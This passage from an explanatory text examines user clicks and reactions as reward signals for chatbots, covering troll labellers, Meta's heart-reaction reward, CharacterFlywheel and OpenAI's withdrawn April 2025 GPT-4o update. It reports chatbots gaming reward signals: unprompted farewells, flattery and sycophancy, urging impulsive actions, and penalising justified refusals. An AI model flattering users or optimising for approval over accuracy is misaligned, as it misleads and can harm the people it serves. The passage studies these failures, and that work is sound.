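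Inferred labels cover far more conversations than clicks do. In *Reading Between the Lines*, the user's next message gave an estimate of satisfaction in about 67% of conversations, while thumbs ratings gave one in 2%. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found only 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant, but 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones. After a language model had checked them, they counted all of these as signs of dissatisfaction. Some are probably harmless, since a user who liked a joke might repeat the request to get another.

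### Users who label in bad faith

Some users give wrong labels on purpose. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, simulated this with 200 messages labelled safe or unsafe, about ten from each user. When every user was honest, a classifier trained on the labels had an error rate of 4%. They then made half the users "trolls" of various kinds and compared ways of removing the bad labels.

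| Behaviour of the trolls | Nothing removed | Suspicious labels removed | Suspicious users and labels removed | All troll data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Call everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Call everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Write only subtly unsafe messages and call them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues looked for suspicious labels by training classifiers on part of the data and comparing their predictions with the labels in the rest. One disagreement may be the classifier's mistake, but repeated disagreements with the same user are less likely to be. If a classifier is wrong 10% of the time at random, it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of disagreeing with an honest user on eight or more of ten labels.

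The method backfired on the trolls in the last row, called "gaslight trolls" in the paper. The training data contained no correctly labelled messages of the kind they wrote, so the classifier had little to compare their labels with.

Judging users also requires several labels from each one. The programmers in *Reading Between the Lines* averaged 97 turns each, which at a click rate of 0.6% is less than one click per person. Even with enough clicks, it can be hard to tell whether a user who often disagrees with the classifier is a troll or just holds an unusual view. The same difficulty arose in screening the DICES raters.

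### Meta's heart-reaction model

Han and colleagues used hearts to train Meta AI, partly because users who gave more of them tended to stay. If the share of responses that got a heart on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This doesn't show that earning more hearts keeps people coming back, because people who already like the chatbot may both give hearts and return.

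The researchers trained a classifier, which they call P[Love], to estimate

P[Love] = P(the user gives a heart | context, response).

The classifier was a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained with the usual cross-entropy loss on a million conversations. Because hearts are so rare, their share of the examples was raised to 10%. If those 100,000 hearts were all different, they would have come from roughly 100 million messages. On new conversations, the classifier scored a response with a heart above one without 85% of the time.

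A click labels a single response, so Han and colleagues also tested how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is trained without comparisons. From a public set of paired responses, they kept one response per pair, with a yes-or-no label, and trained a classifier on those. It was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response than one trained on the pairs.

P[Love] was good at predicting how often real users would give hearts to new versions of the chatbot. Across ten versions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in that rate. However, none of the ten had been trained directly on hearts, so they hadn't learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

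Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. All three had rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and two also had a reward from P[Love]. In a live test, each version answered at least a million messages from randomly assigned users.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
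| Change in heart rate, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is real but small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. The P[Love] scores rose by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than the hearts did, though both figures are within the live test's margins of error.

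The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. It also learned to say goodbye, because users often give a heart as they leave and many of the hearts in the training data were therefore for farewells. The version with the highest weight sometimes said "bye" turn after turn to a user who hadn't asked to leave. Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

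Saying "bye" more often can't explain much of the 28% increase, though. Messages containing the word were twice as likely as average to get a heart, so using it in 2.1% more responses would raise the heart rate by only about 2%. Most of the increase probably came from the warmer tone.

The responses that P[Love] scored highest were often emotional and frequently farewells. The classifier was also poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. It sometimes penalised justified refusals because users seldom reward refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to protect justified refusals.

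For the user with the headache, such a classifier might score reply A's sympathy above reply C's advice and be poor at detecting that reply B is dangerous. A developer could reasonably use it to choose between two wordings of reply C.

### CharacterFlywheel

Another team at Meta was more cautious. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a model trained on annotators' comparisons. The team also trained classifiers to predict several user reactions and found two reliable enough to use: whether the user would continue the conversation within 10 minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up.

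The two classifiers tended to agree with the comparison model about which versions were better, but Nie and colleagues decided that they were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. They found four biases:

- **Delayed feedback.** Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and click on the final answer instead. The classifier therefore favours long answers over questions such as "Which painkiller are you taking?"
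- **Endings.** Users tend to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- **Different rates by subject.** The proportion of positive to negative labels varies between, for example, romantic role-play and image generation, so the classifier can score well by recognising the subject.
- **Earlier messages.** The classifier gives too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed and too little to the latest response.

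They also cite the failure of version 12. During its development, a reward model trained on users' conversations scored the new version's responses higher than the old one's 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, active users engaged 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues blame training that optimised the chatbot too heavily for one reward model, and they now treat it as a warning if a reward model scores the new version's responses higher more than 65% of the time. They don't make clear how much the click classifiers contributed, so version 12 is better evidence against over-optimising than against using clicks.

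After this, they used the click classifiers only as extra scores for ranking candidate responses, and trained on the best ones. Ranking candidates for the same message should reduce the last two biases, because all the candidates share a subject and a history. It doesn't remove the first two, since one candidate may still be longer or more flattering than another.

The change is also less drastic than it sounds, because the chatbot still learns from responses that the classifiers helped to choose. Han and colleagues trained their chatbot in a similar way, on the best of four candidate responses, and it still produced the unwanted farewells. CharacterFlywheel probably gets more protection from giving clicks a minor role beside annotators' comparisons, and from having researchers watch for scores that rise suspiciously fast.

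### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure involving users' clicks is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory also sometimes made sycophancy worse, according to OpenAI, though it had no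 evidence of a broad effect.

Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes takes 0.4 points off that lead. Any one of them leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.6. With all three, the flattering reply wins by 0.2, and no change is the sole cause. OpenAI would have had to train the same update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to find out how much they contributed, and its account includes no such comparison.

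OpenAI's checks before launch missed the problem. Its offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In a live comparison, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The measures in such comparisons include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the test partly relied on the same kind of signal as the new reward. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, a more flattering model will score well on both the reward and the live comparison.

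Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company launched anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

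OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when live comparisons look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not say it would stop using clicks, and it noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

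### What users know that raters don't

The best argument for using clicks is that users know what they wanted, while a rater reading the conversation has to guess. A programmer can run the code, and a cook can tell whether the recipe suits the ingredients in the kitchen. Users also bring subjects, languages and moods that a developer writing test questions would not think of, and far more of them than any team of raters could cover.

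Language models seem to miss some of what users know. Hong and colleagues asked 26 models to predict whether real users had reacted well or badly to 2,000 responses, split evenly between the two. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 75.3% of the time but recognised only 61.5% of the bad reactions. Their own classifier, trained on user reactions, recognised 72.4% of the bad reactions but misjudged more of the good ones, so its overall accuracy was only slightly higher, at 77.2%. A different threshold might have given Claude a similar balance between the two kinds of error, and some reactions may be impossible to predict from the conversation.

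Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) provide more direct evidence in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had a language model plant one error in each of 2,000 answers, then had Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B each revise the answers with and without feedback. Gemini corrected 95.6% of the answers when the feedback explained how to fix the error, and 86.3% without feedback.

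A thumbs-down contains much less information, so a further test on a smaller sample is more relevant. Stating only that the answer was wrong raised the share corrected from 86.3% to 89.7% for Gemini and from 49.2% to 59.5% for Qwen. This simulated feedback was always right, because the model that planted the error also wrote the feedback. Real thumbs-downs are sometimes mistaken, so they should help less.

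The researchers then looked at the planted errors that Gemini had fixed only with feedback. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions and preferred the corrected one just 54.6% of the time. They argue that this explains a more pessimistic result in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which had described feedback as a noisy learning signal, partly because an automatic scorer preferred responses written from scratch to those revised with feedback. A scorer that can't recognise the errors users point out will undervalue the corrections.

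Users' feedback is also noisy. In real conversations, a model classified only 47.9% of users' complaints as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it isn't vegan, the complaint is fair, but a chatbot that learned from it to give everyone vegan recipes would be worse. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested revisions within a conversation and did not train a model on the feedback, so their results don't show that clicks are safe to use as a reward.

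Clicks are more useful for finding problems than for deciding what counts as a problem. Suppose 2% of all responses contain a serious factual error, but 10% of those with a thumbs-down do. Raters who check 500 thumbs-down responses would find about 50 with errors, compared with 10 in a random 500, and they could record what was wrong with each. The developer would still need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate and to catch dangerous responses that users liked.

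Even a well-informed user can click too early to know whether the advice helped. Someone who gets reply B usually clicks before taking the second tablet, when they know only that they liked the answer. A developer could ask again a few days later whether the advice had helped. Fewer people would respond, but their responses would reflect what happened after they followed the advice.
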